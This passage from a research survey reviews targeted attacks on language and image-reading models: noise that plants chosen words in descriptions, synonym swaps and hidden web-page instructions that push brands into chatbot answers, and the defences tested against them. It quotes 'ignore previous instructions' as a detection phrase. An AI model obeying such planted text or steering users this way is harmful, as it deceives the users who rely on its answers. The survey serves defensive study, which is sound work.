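| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 64–69% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 58–72% | 61% | 32% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 97% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 94–100% | 88% | 72% |

With 100 pairs and a true rate of 60%, chance can easily move a result ten points up or down. The commercial models' output is also partly random, so the same picture can succeed once and fail the next time. The figures from 1,000 pairs are more reliable, with a margin of error of about three points. In those figures, M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Astra is closer to 50% than to 60%, but still far higher than M-Attack's.

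This variation makes it hard to tell how much each part of M-Attack-V2 contributes. Without the averaging over crops and the extra target pictures, success fell from 68% to 49% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 32% on GPT-6 Luna. These drops are probably too large to be chance. Removing a third part, which carries information over from earlier steps, raised success on Astra by two points and lowered it on Luna by twelve. Neither change is larger than the differences between the paper's repeated results for Luna.

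The judge is another source of doubt, because GPT-6.1 Sol scored all the newer models' descriptions, including its own. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra write keywords for the 900 target pictures without human labels. On the 100 pictures with both human and Astra keywords, the two sets led to the same decision in 87% to 93% of cases, depending on the threshold. That is good agreement, but it doesn't test whether the judge is too lenient in matching descriptions to keywords.

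### Different figures for the same attack

M-Attack's reported success depends heavily on who ran it and on which model. In *DarkLLM*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, which uses a language model to turn a written instruction into noise. All results in the table use a similarity threshold of 0.3 and a noise limit of 16.

| Study | Model attacked | Pictures | M-Attack's success |
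|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 | 95% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 | 87% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 | 86% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 100 | 63% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5, low effort | 100 | 98% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 40% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 1,000 | 28% |

The choice of model explains the largest differences. Using the same attack, Zhao and colleagues got 98% on GPT-5 and 40% on GPT-6 Astra. All three studies used the same threshold, so it can't explain any of the differences.

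One possible cause of the nine-point gap between the two 100-picture results on GPT-4o is that Sun and colleagues used two surrogates, while Li and colleagues used three. When Li and colleagues dropped one of their three, success on GPT-4o fell to between 66% and 91%, depending on which they dropped, so the missing surrogate could account for the whole gap. The choice of pictures could as well, since Li and colleagues' result fell by eight points when they moved from 100 pictures to 1,000.

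The judge might also have contributed. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to match keywords, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o for older models and GPT-6.1 Sol for newer ones, and Sun and colleagues don't name theirs. None of these studies reports scoring the same descriptions with two judges, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Sun and colleagues also report the average similarity between the descriptions of the altered photograph and of the target. For M-Attack, it was 0.47 on GPT-4o and 0.29 on GPT-5-mini, the latter just below the threshold for success. The typical description therefore has a theme related to the target but does not describe it faithfully.

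*DarkLLM* comes closer to letting an attacker choose words, because the instruction contains a caption for the model to produce. An attacker can add the same noise to any picture. The larger of its two versions succeeded 68% of the time on GPT-4o and 61% on Gemini 3 Flash. But Sun and colleagues trained it by matching the embeddings of target pictures, and they report no keyword matching rate, so these figures don't show how often particular words from the caption appeared.

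Zhao and colleagues tested SGHA-Attack, another method from 2026, on the six commercial models and got success rates of only 1% to 4%. Its creators had not released the generated pictures that guide the search, so Zhao and colleagues used the official code's fallback, which relies on the target picture alone. They also averaged over three surrogates, while the official code attacks one. The low success rates may be due more to the missing pictures than to the method itself.

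In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026), Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report much higher rates on other models than the 60% on GPT-6 Astra. They argue that surrogates often focus on different parts of a picture from the model under attack. Their method, VISTA, covers parts of a photograph, asks an image-reading model to describe what is left, and uses the changes in its answers to decide where to concentrate the noise.

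One version of VISTA puts these questions to the commercial model itself, and it succeeded up to 97% of the time across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other version questions an openly available model and doesn't contact the commercial model until the final test. It succeeded up to 93% of the time, so questioning the real target seems to help only a little. These figures are the best results, not averages, and M-Attack-V2 had already reached 96% to 100% on GPT-5, so they don't show that VISTA would do better than M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra.

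### What happens to the original description

None of the attacks in these image studies is designed to preserve the rest of the description. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy count an attack as successful only if the model describes the target picture's content and not the original photograph's. In the other three studies, the attack moves the whole photograph towards the target, and the researchers check only for the target's content when they measure success.

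Those measures can't distinguish a planted detail from a complete replacement. Suppose a photograph shows a woman on a beach and the target shows a dog on a sofa. "A woman on a beach with a dog" and "A dog asleep on a sofa" both contain "dog", so both pass the loosest keyword threshold. The judge scoring similarity is also instructed not to penalise extra information unless it contradicts the other text, so the first description could pass that test too. An attacker who hopes to change one fact and leave everything else believable would want only the first description.

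The printed examples suggest that the attack often replaces the whole description. Li and colleagues show GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 giving answers that almost completely match the target picture. This is the best outcome for their purposes, but it also makes the attack easier to catch, because anyone who can see the photograph will notice that the description doesn't match it.

Cao and colleagues also asked the model an unrelated question about the same picture, which can detect whether an attack has replaced everything the model reports about it. But their attack rarely planted its false answer on GPT-4, so their results don't show how a successful transfer affects the rest of a description.

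## A user study of prompts altered to promote a brand

Researchers usually judge keyword attacks by the model's output alone, but an attacker who wants to sell something also needs people to read that output and trust it. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2025) tested both the output and people's responses to it. They replaced a few words of a chatbot prompt with synonyms to make the reply more likely to mention a chosen brand, political party or country. They then showed some of the brand prompts and replies to 845 people.

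### An attacker who suggests prompts

The user in this scenario is innocent, and the attacker is whoever supplied the prompt. Many chatbots suggest prompts, some services offer to improve a user's prompt, and some websites publish ready-made prompts. The attacker can't change the model's weights or give it hidden instructions, but can test prompts on it in advance. The user sees the whole prompt before sending it, so both the prompt and the reply have to look ordinary.

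The attacker only wants the brand to come up more often than it otherwise would. Rival brands can appear too, and any word that evokes the brand counts as a mention, such as "MacBook" for Apple.

Lin and colleagues measured success as a change in the probability that a reply mentions the target brand, because these models choose their words partly at random. They generated 1,000 replies to each prompt and counted how many mentioned the brand within the first 64 tokens. If the share rises from 20% to 50%, the improvement is 30 percentage points, but half of the replies still don't mention the brand. This is a weaker goal than in the attacks on translators, which fail if the keyword is missing.

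### Building and ranking the prompts

Lin and colleagues first wrote 524 ordinary prompts with ChatGPT's help. Most were questions about the best product in one of 77 categories, and the rest were about 11 societal topics, such as the most influential US president.

Different phrasings of the same question already gave very different results. Google's Gemma never mentioned Instant Pot in response to one request for a pressure cooker, and always mentioned it in response to another. But only the second request asked for features such as "multiple cooking presets or a digital display". The model may have been answering a different question, much as a translator does in an invalid success.

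Synonyms change the request less. Standard synonym dictionaries turned out to be unsuitable (one offered "raw" for "newest"), so Lin and colleagues compiled their own, with 94 words in 36 groups for the product prompts. The combinations multiply quickly, and one prompt had 6,144 possible versions. Generating 1,000 replies to each would take far too long, so they ranked the versions $x$ by a loss:

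$$\ell(x) = -\log \Pr(\text{the reply to } x \text{ begins with a member of } T)$$

Here $T$ is the set of target words. Suppose one version of the prompt gives the reply a 2% chance of starting with "MacBook" and a 3% chance of starting with "Apple". Its loss is $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.0. If another version doubles both chances, its loss is about 2.3, so it ranks higher.

The loss needs the model's logits but not its gradients. It is a rough guide to success because it is based only on the very start of the reply, while a mention anywhere in the first 64 tokens counts as a success. Show-and-Fool's loss instead uses the best position in the whole caption.

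### A large maximum and a small average

The tests covered six openly available models: Llama 2, two versions of Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. The largest had 8 billion parameters. For each model, Lin and colleagues picked the lowest-loss version of the prompt in each of 2,207 prompt-target combinations.

The largest increase in the chance of a mention was 78.3 percentage points. The average increase was between 0.43 and 2.05 points for brands, depending on the model, and between 0.26 and 1.68 points for societal targets. These averages cover only targets mentioned in 0.1% to 50% of replies to the original prompt. An average over all targets would probably be lower, since the chance of a mention can't rise much for a brand that already appears in nearly every reply.

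Swapping synonyms has very little effect in a typical prompt but a large effect in a few. Those few matter most when the attacker can choose the prompt. Someone who publishes a prompt library can test thousands of prompts and publish only the ones that work. A service that rewrites whatever its users type can't select prompts this way, so its results should be closer to the average.

Even the average increase of two points might be worth more than the attack costs. Lin and colleagues put the price of showing one online advertisement at $0.004 to $0.01, so a two-point increase is worth 8 to 20 cents per thousand uses of a prompt. They estimate the cost of an attack from a single run of the model, which seems too low, because ranking 6,144 versions takes at least 6,144 runs. At their cheapest rate, those runs cost about 37 cents, which an attacker would recover after a few thousand uses of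 the prompt.

The researchers can't fully explain why some prompts are so sensitive. One guess is that certain words often appear near a brand name in the training data, as "reliable" does near "Netflix", but they couldn't find such a word for every successful prompt.

Some of the changes also worked on a commercial model. Replacing "ultimate" with "premier" in "Can you recommend the ultimate gas station for fueling up?" raised mentions of Shell from 10% to 57% on Gemma and from 42% to 90% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the prompts that worked best on the chat version of Llama 3, the relative gains on the two models had a correlation of 0.86, compared with less than 0.4 for most other pairs of models. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and the study included no newer commercial model.

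### How the user study worked

Lin and colleagues recruited 845 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and divided them into 12 groups. Each of six products or services had one group for the original prompt and one for the altered prompt. Each person saw only one prompt and one reply.

Participants imagined that they were shopping for the product and that a chatbot had suggested the prompt. After at least ten seconds, they rated how clear the prompt was, how likely they were to use it and whether it was biased towards a brand. They also said whether anything about it stood out. They then watched a reply appear word by word and answered four similar questions about it, none of them about bias. Finally, they named the brand they would pick based on the reply, all the brands it recommended and its top recommendation.

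The replies came from Gemma and the chat version of Llama 3. People in the same group saw different replies, and the brand appeared in the same share of these replies as in the full set of 1,000.

The six pairs of prompts were not typical. Lin and colleagues chose products that people cared about and might ask a chatbot about, then used the pairs with the largest increases in mentions. With about 70 people in each group, the study was too small to test an average prompt. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 people per group.

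### Whether people noticed the alteration

Lin and colleagues used Mann-Whitney tests to check whether one group tended to give higher ratings than the other, and chi-squared tests to compare the yes-or-no answers. They added equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin (here 0.5), because failing to find a difference doesn't show that two groups are alike. The equivalence tests weren't in the plan they had registered in advance. They also corrected for the number of tests run on each product.

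By these tests, the original and altered versions were equivalent in 42 of 48 comparisons. Two of the other six were inconclusive, and three favoured the altered version. For example, people rated their satisfaction with the replies to the altered parcel delivery prompt 0.55 points higher on a seven-point scale.

The last exception was the altered games console prompt, which people rated 0.8 points less clear. This was probably the prompt in which the attack had changed "diverse gaming options" to "dissimilar gaming options". The new phrase is odd English, which shows that even a hand-made synonym dictionary can allow some bad substitutions.

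Participants showed little sign of suspicion. Their average ratings of the prompt's bias on a five-point scale never differed by more than 0.07 points between the two versions. The share who said that something stood out differed by at most 10 percentage points. It was slightly higher for the altered version in eight of twelve comparisons, so a larger study might find a small effect.

These results show that people who see only the altered prompt don't find it strange. They might notice the change if they saw both versions, but a real user would rarely see both. Careful reading wouldn't help much either, because nothing about the word "premier" suggests a connection to Shell.

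### Whether people noticed the brand

The table shows the share of participants who named the target brand, first with the original prompt and then with the altered one. Differences marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Product | Would pick it | Listed it among the recommendations | Named it as the top recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 25% → 57% | 34% → 80% | 35% → 83% |
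| Internet provider | 24% → 39% (n.s.) | 46% → 78% | 34% → 51% (n.s.) |
| Parcel delivery | 11% → 41% | 23% → 59% | 14% → 44% |
| Games console | 0% → 11% | 18% → 65% | 0% → 1% (n.s.) |
| Investment platform | 14% → 40% | 38% → 58% | 14% → 43% |
| Laptop | 5% → 7% (n.s.) | 61% → 74% (n.s.) | 1% → 0% (n.s.) |

On average, the altered prompts raised the share of people who listed the brand by 32 percentage points and the share who would pick it by 20. The second increase matters more to an advertiser, since the first mostly shows, unsurprisingly, that people notice a brand named in a short text.

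The games console results show that a brand can be mentioned without being recommended. With the altered prompt, 65% of people listed the target brand, but only 11% would pick it and 1% thought it was the top recommendation. A test that only counts keywords would have scored this as one of the most successful attacks. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between content that appears in an answer and content that the AI system endorses to the user.

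People were also 5.9% less likely to name the brand as the top recommendation, and 1.7% less likely to pick it, for every ten words later it appeared in the reply. This analysis was exploratory, but it supports choosing a loss that favours early mentions.

### What an imagined shopping trip can show

Lin and colleagues avoided political prompts and tested shopping instead, a sensible setting for a first test because it is familiar and unlikely to upset anyone. But people may be much harder to sway about a party or a country than about a parcel service. The study therefore provides little evidence about propaganda, although the attack also shifted mentions of societal targets.

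The choices were also hypothetical. Participants spent no money, couldn't ask the chatbot anything else and had to name a brand "based on this response", which encouraged them to repeat what they had just read. A real shopper can check prices and reviews, and may already have a favourite brand.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a more realistic test in which 2,012 people chose an e-book they could keep. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 27% did, which was not a significant increase. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, 61% chose a sponsored book, and only 22% of that group reported noticing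 any bias.

This chatbot was set up to serve the seller, whereas in Lin and colleagues' scenario the model is neutral and only the prompt is manipulated. The neutral listing is therefore the closer comparison, and it suggests that prominence alone may sway real choices much less than hypothetical ones. The comparison is inexact because the replies in Lin and colleagues' study could also recommend the brand in words.

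### Text added to product pages

A seller can also leave the user's prompt alone and change the product information the chatbot reads. The user may never see this text, so it doesn't have to look natural.

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave Llama 2 a list of ten invented coffee machines and asked it for an affordable one. They used gradients to find a string that, when added to one machine's entry, made the model likely to list that machine first. This method is close to a white-box keyword attack with the position fixed. The string was gibberish, with fragments such as "expect formatted XVI RETedly". After 100 search steps, a $199 machine that the model had almost never recommended rose to the top of the list.

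The effect depended on the order of the products. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the list, the string improved the machine's rank only about 40% of the time. For a second machine, it lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. Shuffling the products during the search for the string largely fixed both problems.

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, attacked deployed services with readable text. They published web pages for invented cameras and hid an instruction on one page, in tiny white letters, telling the chatbot to recommend only that camera. Bing Copilot then recommended it 2.5 times as often as a comparable invented camera. Without the attack, Bing had always recommended both, so the attack worked by making Bing recommend the rival less often. When the invented cameras competed with real brands such as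 Nikon, the hidden instruction raised their recommendation rate from 34% to 59%.

In most of these tests the prompt told the chatbot to search the researchers' own website, which ordinary shoppers wouldn't do. Nestaas and colleagues also found that each seller gained by attacking, whether or not the others did, but when they all attacked, every product got fewer recommendations than if none had.

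### Rewording, persuasion and instructions

A model can learn to ignore orders from a web page, but a synonym swap contains no orders and no claims about any brand. Promotional text falls between the two because it contains claims but no orders. Nestaas and colleagues point out that a shop claiming to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" is doing what ordinary search optimisation has always encouraged, so it is hard to say where manipulation begins.

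Nestaas and colleagues found explicit instructions the most effective for search engines in 2024. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, found the reverse on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and tours, and edited one of the web pages the model read. With up to 20 attempts each, visible claims and made-up rankings moved the target to first place in 10 of 12 trials, and visible instructions did so in 2 of 12. Newer models may be better at refusing instructions in web pages, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

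Across all their techniques, Caville and colleagues got the target into first place in 62 of 124 trials. With unedited pages, it never came first in 160 runs. When they reused the successful edits in new sessions, the target came first 94% of the time on Haiku and 58% on Sonnet. They gave the models a fixed set of saved pages, so the results don't show whether an edited page would turn up in a live search.

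*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of promoting a product, mainly on a small Llama model. Kumar and Lakkaraju's method moved none of its targets to first place, compared with 22% for having an AI model rewrite the whole description persuasively and 24% for a search that repeatedly queried the ranking model. The comparison puts Kumar and Lakkaraju's method at a disadvantage, because it produced usable text for only 30 of the 729 products, and those 30 came from a dataset on which no method did well. It was also tested with a ranking prompt it had not been optimised for.

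The test procedure greatly affected the scores. *StealthRank* (2025) describes a method that aims for more fluent text than Kumar and Lakkaraju's gibberish. The same StealthRank texts scored 0.25 with its own evaluation script and 0.05 with the shared one, on a scale where 1 means a move from last place to first. Nimase and colleagues used an AI judge rather than people to look for manipulation, so their results can't be compared with Lin and colleagues' on how suspicious the text looks to readers.

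### Use outside the laboratory

Companies already use a cruder version of Lin and colleagues' scenario. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that open a chatbot with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, which could affect later conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. As in Lin and colleagues' scenario, the user submits a prompt that someone else wrote for their own benefit, but here anyone who reads the prompt can spot the instruction. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varies between chatbots but gives no success rates.

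In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional servers for instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed about 15,400, of which roughly 1,500 tried to improve or damage someone's reputation. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. In tests on 13 models, the instructions rarely worked. The highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and it fell to about 1% or less when the input included the page's structure.

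Both searches were for telltale phrases, such as "remember" or "ignore previous instructions". They would have missed promotional claims that contain no instructions, the kind that worked best in Caville and colleagues' tests. They would also have missed a prompt altered with synonyms, since it contains no such phrase and reads like any other question.

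## Tests of defences

Researchers have tried several defences against attacks like these, such as retraining the model on altered inputs, making the model harder to copy and cleaning up the input. Hardly anyone has tested these defences against an attacker who wants a particular word to appear in the output. Most tests measure general damage to the output, or whether the attacker can dictate all of it.

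### Training translators on misspelled text

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answer for the altered inputs. For weights $\theta$, an input $x$, a correct output $y$ and an alteration $\delta$ of limited size, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)$$

The inner step looks for the most damaging alteration, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on it.

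Ebrahimi and colleagues trained translation models on sentences with character edits. A full search for edits to every training sentence would have been too slow, so they made one gradient-guided edit to every word at once. Training still took three times as long as usual. The table gives BLEU scores for French-English translators trained in four ways. The last column gives scores on text with the letters of each word in random order.

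| Added to the clean training text | Clean text | Guided edits | Scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.54 | 5.36 | 4.75 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 13.60 | 6.82 |
| Guided edits | 37.15 | 31.94 | 7.78 |
| Guided edits, human typos and scrambled words | 37.81 | 30.01 | 34.42 |

Training on guided edits restored most of the lost quality, with almost no loss on clean text. The German and Czech models' scores also rose, from 5.50 to 26.51 and from 5.93 to 19.42 respectively. The comparison with training on random edits is not entirely fair, because the attack on the randomly trained model started from text that already contained random edits, while the attack on the guided model started from clean text.

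The test was untargeted and used the same kind of attack as the training, with one edit in every word. The guided model did badly on scrambled words, which it hadn't been trained on. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't rerun their muting and replacement attacks on the retrained models. Those attacks make at least two edits to a single word in all five printed examples, so it isn't clear that the retrained models would resist them.

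### How an average hides a planted word

BLEU would be a poor measure of resistance to keyword attacks even in a better-matched test. If an attacker changed one word in the middle of one in every hundred 20-word translations, the new set would score 99.9 out of 100 against the old set. If the attacker changed one such word in every translation, the score would still be about 86.

The retrained French model's BLEU fell by 14% under attack, from 37.15 to 31.94. One wrong word in the middle of every 20-word translation would cause about the same loss. The actual errors were probably less uniform, but a few garbled sentences and a "not" missing from every sentence can produce the same score, so a developer who cares about particular words has to count them.

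### Misleading a copied model

After using copies of commercial translation systems to attack the originals, Wallace and colleagues designed a defence to make copying less useful. For each sentence, it generates 100 alternative translations and discards any that overlap too little with the normal one, as measured by BLEU. From the rest, it picks the translation whose training gradient points furthest away from the normal translation's gradient. Training on these translations should therefore make a copy imitate the original less well. The defender doesn't have the attacker's copy, so it calculates the gradients with ten saved versions of another translation system.

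They tested this defence on their own translator, using scrambled inputs that still produce a chosen threat or insult. The transfer rate fell from 38% to 32.5%, 29.5% and 27.0% with minimum overlaps of 90, 80 and 70 respectively. The rate between translators trained on separate data was 11.5%, so copying added 26.5 percentage points, and the strongest setting (70) removed about 40% of that increase.

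The defence lowers translation quality somewhat. In one comparison, the defended translator's BLEU fell from 34.6 to 33.8 and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7. The service also has to generate and process 100 candidates for every sentence. Because only BLEU limits the changes, a replacement can be slightly wrong. For example, one printed candidate translates the German for "other places in the country" as "another place in the country".

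In this test, the attacker tried to make the service produce a whole chosen translation. Wallace and colleagues didn't test the defence against their word replacement attack, which is closer to a keyword attack. The defence also does nothing against an attacker who crafts inputs on a public translator instead of copying the service, though fewer of those inputs transfer to the service.

### Robust image encoders

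Image-reading models such as LLaVA usually rely on the image encoder from CLIP, and attackers exploit that encoder's sensitivity to noise. Several groups have replaced it with one trained to resist noise. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced FARE, an encoder trained to stay close to the original CLIP so that it can be swapped into an existing model. Attackers who changed colour values by up to 4 steps out of 255 could make LLaVA output any of six chosen captions every time when it used the original encoder, but they never succeeded when it used the robust encoders.

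*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, from June 2026, argues that staying close to CLIP limits how robust an encoder can become. It instead trains LLaVA around an encoder that was itself trained from the start on altered web images and their captions. A second version also trains LLaVA's language side on altered images. Each of 25 photographs was attacked with three target captions, at limits of 4 and 8 steps. The attack almost always succeeded against the original encoder. FARE partly resisted at 4 steps, but at 8 the attacks were "largely successful". Both new versions suppressed the attack and still described the photographs well.

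FARE and the two new versions of the encoder lowered caption quality on clean photographs modestly. On CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match human ones, the average score over two datasets was 100.3 with the original encoder, 87.6 with FARE, and 96.1 and 92.1 with the new versions. Adversarial training of a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder failed. The clean score fell to 54.8, and a strong untargeted attack still reduced the score to zero.

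Wang, Xie and colleagues tested stronger noise in *Double Visual Defense* (2025). They also trained an encoder on altered images from the start, which took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. They then trained LLaVA on altered images too. TeCoA in the table is another retrained version of CLIP. Each success rate comes from 60 attacks, with ten photographs for each of six target sentences.

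| Model | Success, 4 steps | Success, 8 steps | Success, 16 steps | CIDEr on clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 121.7 |
| TeCoA | 0% | 0% | 26.7% | 94.0 |
| FARE | 0% | 1.7% | 65.0% | 106.8 |
| New model, trained at 4 steps | 0% | 0% | 20.0% | 116.6 |
| New model, trained at 8 steps | 0% | 0% | 3.3% | 108.6 |

A success rate of zero at 4 steps therefore doesn't mean that the model is safe at 16, the limit used in the main attacks on commercial models. The success rate also depends on the target sentence. At 16 steps, 90% of attacks on FARE succeeded with "Sell your stocks", but only 20% did with a command for sending an email.

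The three tests of FARE at 8 steps gave different results. Wang and colleagues found that one attack in 60 succeeded, *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports that 12% of 75 did, and the June 2026 study describes the attacks as largely successful. One possible reason is that the 2026 team retrained FARE for larger pictures, which have 2.25 times as many pixels for an attacker to change. Wang and colleagues also ran half as many search steps as the other two groups.

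All these tests count an attack as a success only if the model outputs the attacker's whole sentence. This is stricter than a keyword goal, so the zero success rates may understate the risk of keyword attacks. For example, an attack that aimed for "You are too stupid" and got a caption containing only "stupid" would count as a failure. *Robust-LLaVA* gives some reason for concern. As the limit rose from 2 to 8 steps, the average caption score with FARE fell from 93.7 to 53.9, although 88% of the attacks at 8 steps failed. Failed attacks were therefore damaging captions too, but nobody counted which words appeared in them. In Show-and-Fool's tests on an undefended captioner, forcing one keyword also took less noise than forcing a whole caption.

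The opposite error is also possible, because a model that ignores the picture will never output the attacker's sentence and so looks safe. Wang and colleagues suspect that this explains some of TeCoA's resistance, since it gave the least accurate captions of the robust models under attack at 4 steps.

Adding a robust encoder without removing the old one doesn't help much. When *Robust-LLaVA* gave LLaVA both encoders, the clean caption score rose from 110.4 to 125.9, but the score under an untargeted attack at 4 steps fell from 93.2 to 18.1. The attacker could attack the model through the weaker encoder.

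### Cleaning up the picture

Processing each picture before it reaches the model takes fewer resources than retraining. The June 2026 study added random noise to pictures sent to an ordinary LLaVA. A little random noise easily disrupts finely tuned attack noise but barely changes the encoder's features for a clean photograph. As the random noise increased, the similarity between the encoder's features for attacked and clean pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71.

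This defence brought LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. It still helped when the attacker expected random noise and optimised for many noisy versions at once, but according to the paper, the protection doesn't extend to an attacker who knows everything about the defence and adapts to it. The tests measured general damage to captions and answers, not whether chosen words appeared.

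*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested six ways of cleaning pictures to protect commercial models. After JPEG compression, M-Attack-V2, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, still succeeded 56% of the time on average across six models, and the paper's new attack succeeded 80% of the time. DISCO, a trained network that tries to remove attack noise, lowered these rates to 30% and 59%. The new attack therefore succeeded about as often against DISCO as M-Attack-V2 did against JPEG compression. These success rates don't measure how often particular keywords survived the cleaning.

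### Checking text inputs

A service can also screen or alter text before the model reads it. A perplexity filter rejects inputs that score as too unpredictable under a language model. A spelling corrector replaces unknown words with the nearest known ones, and a paraphraser rewrites the whole input to try to break the exact wording that an attack depends on. There seems to be no published test of any of these against keyword attacks on translators, so arguments about whether they would work rely mostly on what the attacks look like.

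A perplexity filter should catch gibberish. It would be less effective against Seq2Sick's single-keyword attacks, which raised average perplexity by only about 60%. Many legitimate sentences with rare names or typing errors presumably have higher perplexity than these attacks, so a threshold low enough to stop the attacks would reject those sentences too.

Spelling correction may help against Ebrahimi and colleagues' attacks, which allowed only edits that produced unknown words, but they cite earlier work in which translation models remained vulnerable even with a spell-checker. Some misspellings are too far from any word to correct, and an attacker who expects a spell-checker can switch to edits that form real words.

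Fluent changes are harder to stop. The edit that made Google Translate report 22°C changed "100°F" to "102°F", which is correctly spelled and no less predictable. A good paraphraser preserves meaning, so it would keep the new number. Swapping "ultimate" for "premier" in a shopping prompt is equally hard to detect. Paraphrasing might undo that swap by chance, but it could just as easily introduce a wording that favours another brand. In translation, any mistake in the paraphrase also ends up in the output.

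People aren't good at spotting fluent changes either. *Sentiment Perception Adversarial Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2023) describes attacks that make a translation sound more positive or negative without changing the sentiment of the source. For each of four translation systems, annotators saw 50 original and 50 altered sentences and tried to tell them apart. Their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A program might still find patterns that people miss, but no published detector seems to have been tested on keyword attacks against translation.

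Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, show how badly a filter can do on attacks its designers hadn't planned for. They test attacks on Laya, which reads a text and picks one of several named options. Laya generates no text, so the results are only an analogy for keyword attacks, though the attacker does want Laya to pick one particular option. Khan and P wrote a sanitiser that removes invisible characters, look-alike letters and sentences containing phrases typical of attacks. They designed it using some families of attack and finalised the code before seeing any results on the others.

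The researchers tested the sanitiser on their own fine-tuned version of Laya. It cut the success rate of the injected sentences used to build it by 72%, from 22.9% to 6.5%. For sentences with new wording, it cut the rate by only 27%, from 36.8% to 27.0%. A second sanitiser, written with the full list of attack families in mind, reduced the success rate of the same new sentences to 15.5%. Much of a filter's apparent strength can therefore come from its designers knowing what the test will contain.

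Averages were misleading here too, because keyword attackers try many strings and keep the best one for each text. Behind the first sanitiser, a typical new attack string worked 18% of the time, but the best of 34 strings for each text worked 84% of the time. After Laya was fine-tuned on attacked examples, a typical string worked only 5% of the time, but the best of 34 still worked on 58% of texts.

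One of Khan and P's checks deletes the option names from the text and measures how much the answer shifts. It caught most of the new sentences and would rank an attacked text as more suspicious than a clean one 95% of the time, but it did no better than chance on character edits. The check would be hard to use for machine translation, because the defender would have to know which of tens of thousands of words the attacker wants.

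### Guarantees for generated text

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. For text classifiers, *CluCERT* (2025) certifies a radius $d$ such that

$$f(w') = f(w) \quad \text{for every } w' \text{ that differs from } w \text{ in at most } d \text{ words}$$

This guarantees that the label stays the same. The direct equivalent for a translator would guarantee that no word of the output changes, which is far more than a defender needs. It would even be undesirable if a changed source word has a different correct translation.

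In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) call an output stable if an attacker can't change any of its tokens, and valid if an attacker can't turn it into any of a chosen set of harmful outputs. If an attacker can make cleaning advice begin with "To sanitize" instead of "You should clean", the advice isn't stable, but it is still valid unless the attacker can also make it recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

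One defence against poisoned training data splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote on every token. An attacker who changes one training example can affect only one model's vote. Suppose 60 models vote for "helps", 35 for "supports" and 5 for "arrests". Switching 13 votes from "helps" to "supports" changes the winner, but making "arrests" win requires switching 29 votes, because it has to overtake both other words. The method can therefore certify that the output stays "helps" if up to 12 training examples are changed, and that it does not become "arrests" if up to 28 are changed.

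In tests with planted triggers, splitting and voting cut attack success from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is slower processing, since every model in the ensemble has to process each request.

This is the closest thing to a certificate against a keyword, but it doesn't cover altered inputs. Every model in the ensemble receives the same sentence, so one edit to it can change all the votes. The basic definition also follows one harmful sentence token by token from the start of the reply, while a keyword can appear anywhere in any sentence.

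Voting can protect against altered inputs when the input comes in separate pieces. Ghitu and Wicker describe a 2024 method by Xiang and colleagues for chatbots that answer from retrieved documents. The model answers from each document separately, and the final answer uses only keywords that appear in many of those answers, so a word planted through one document is left out. A translation model working on a single sentence has no other inputs to outvote it if it has been altered.
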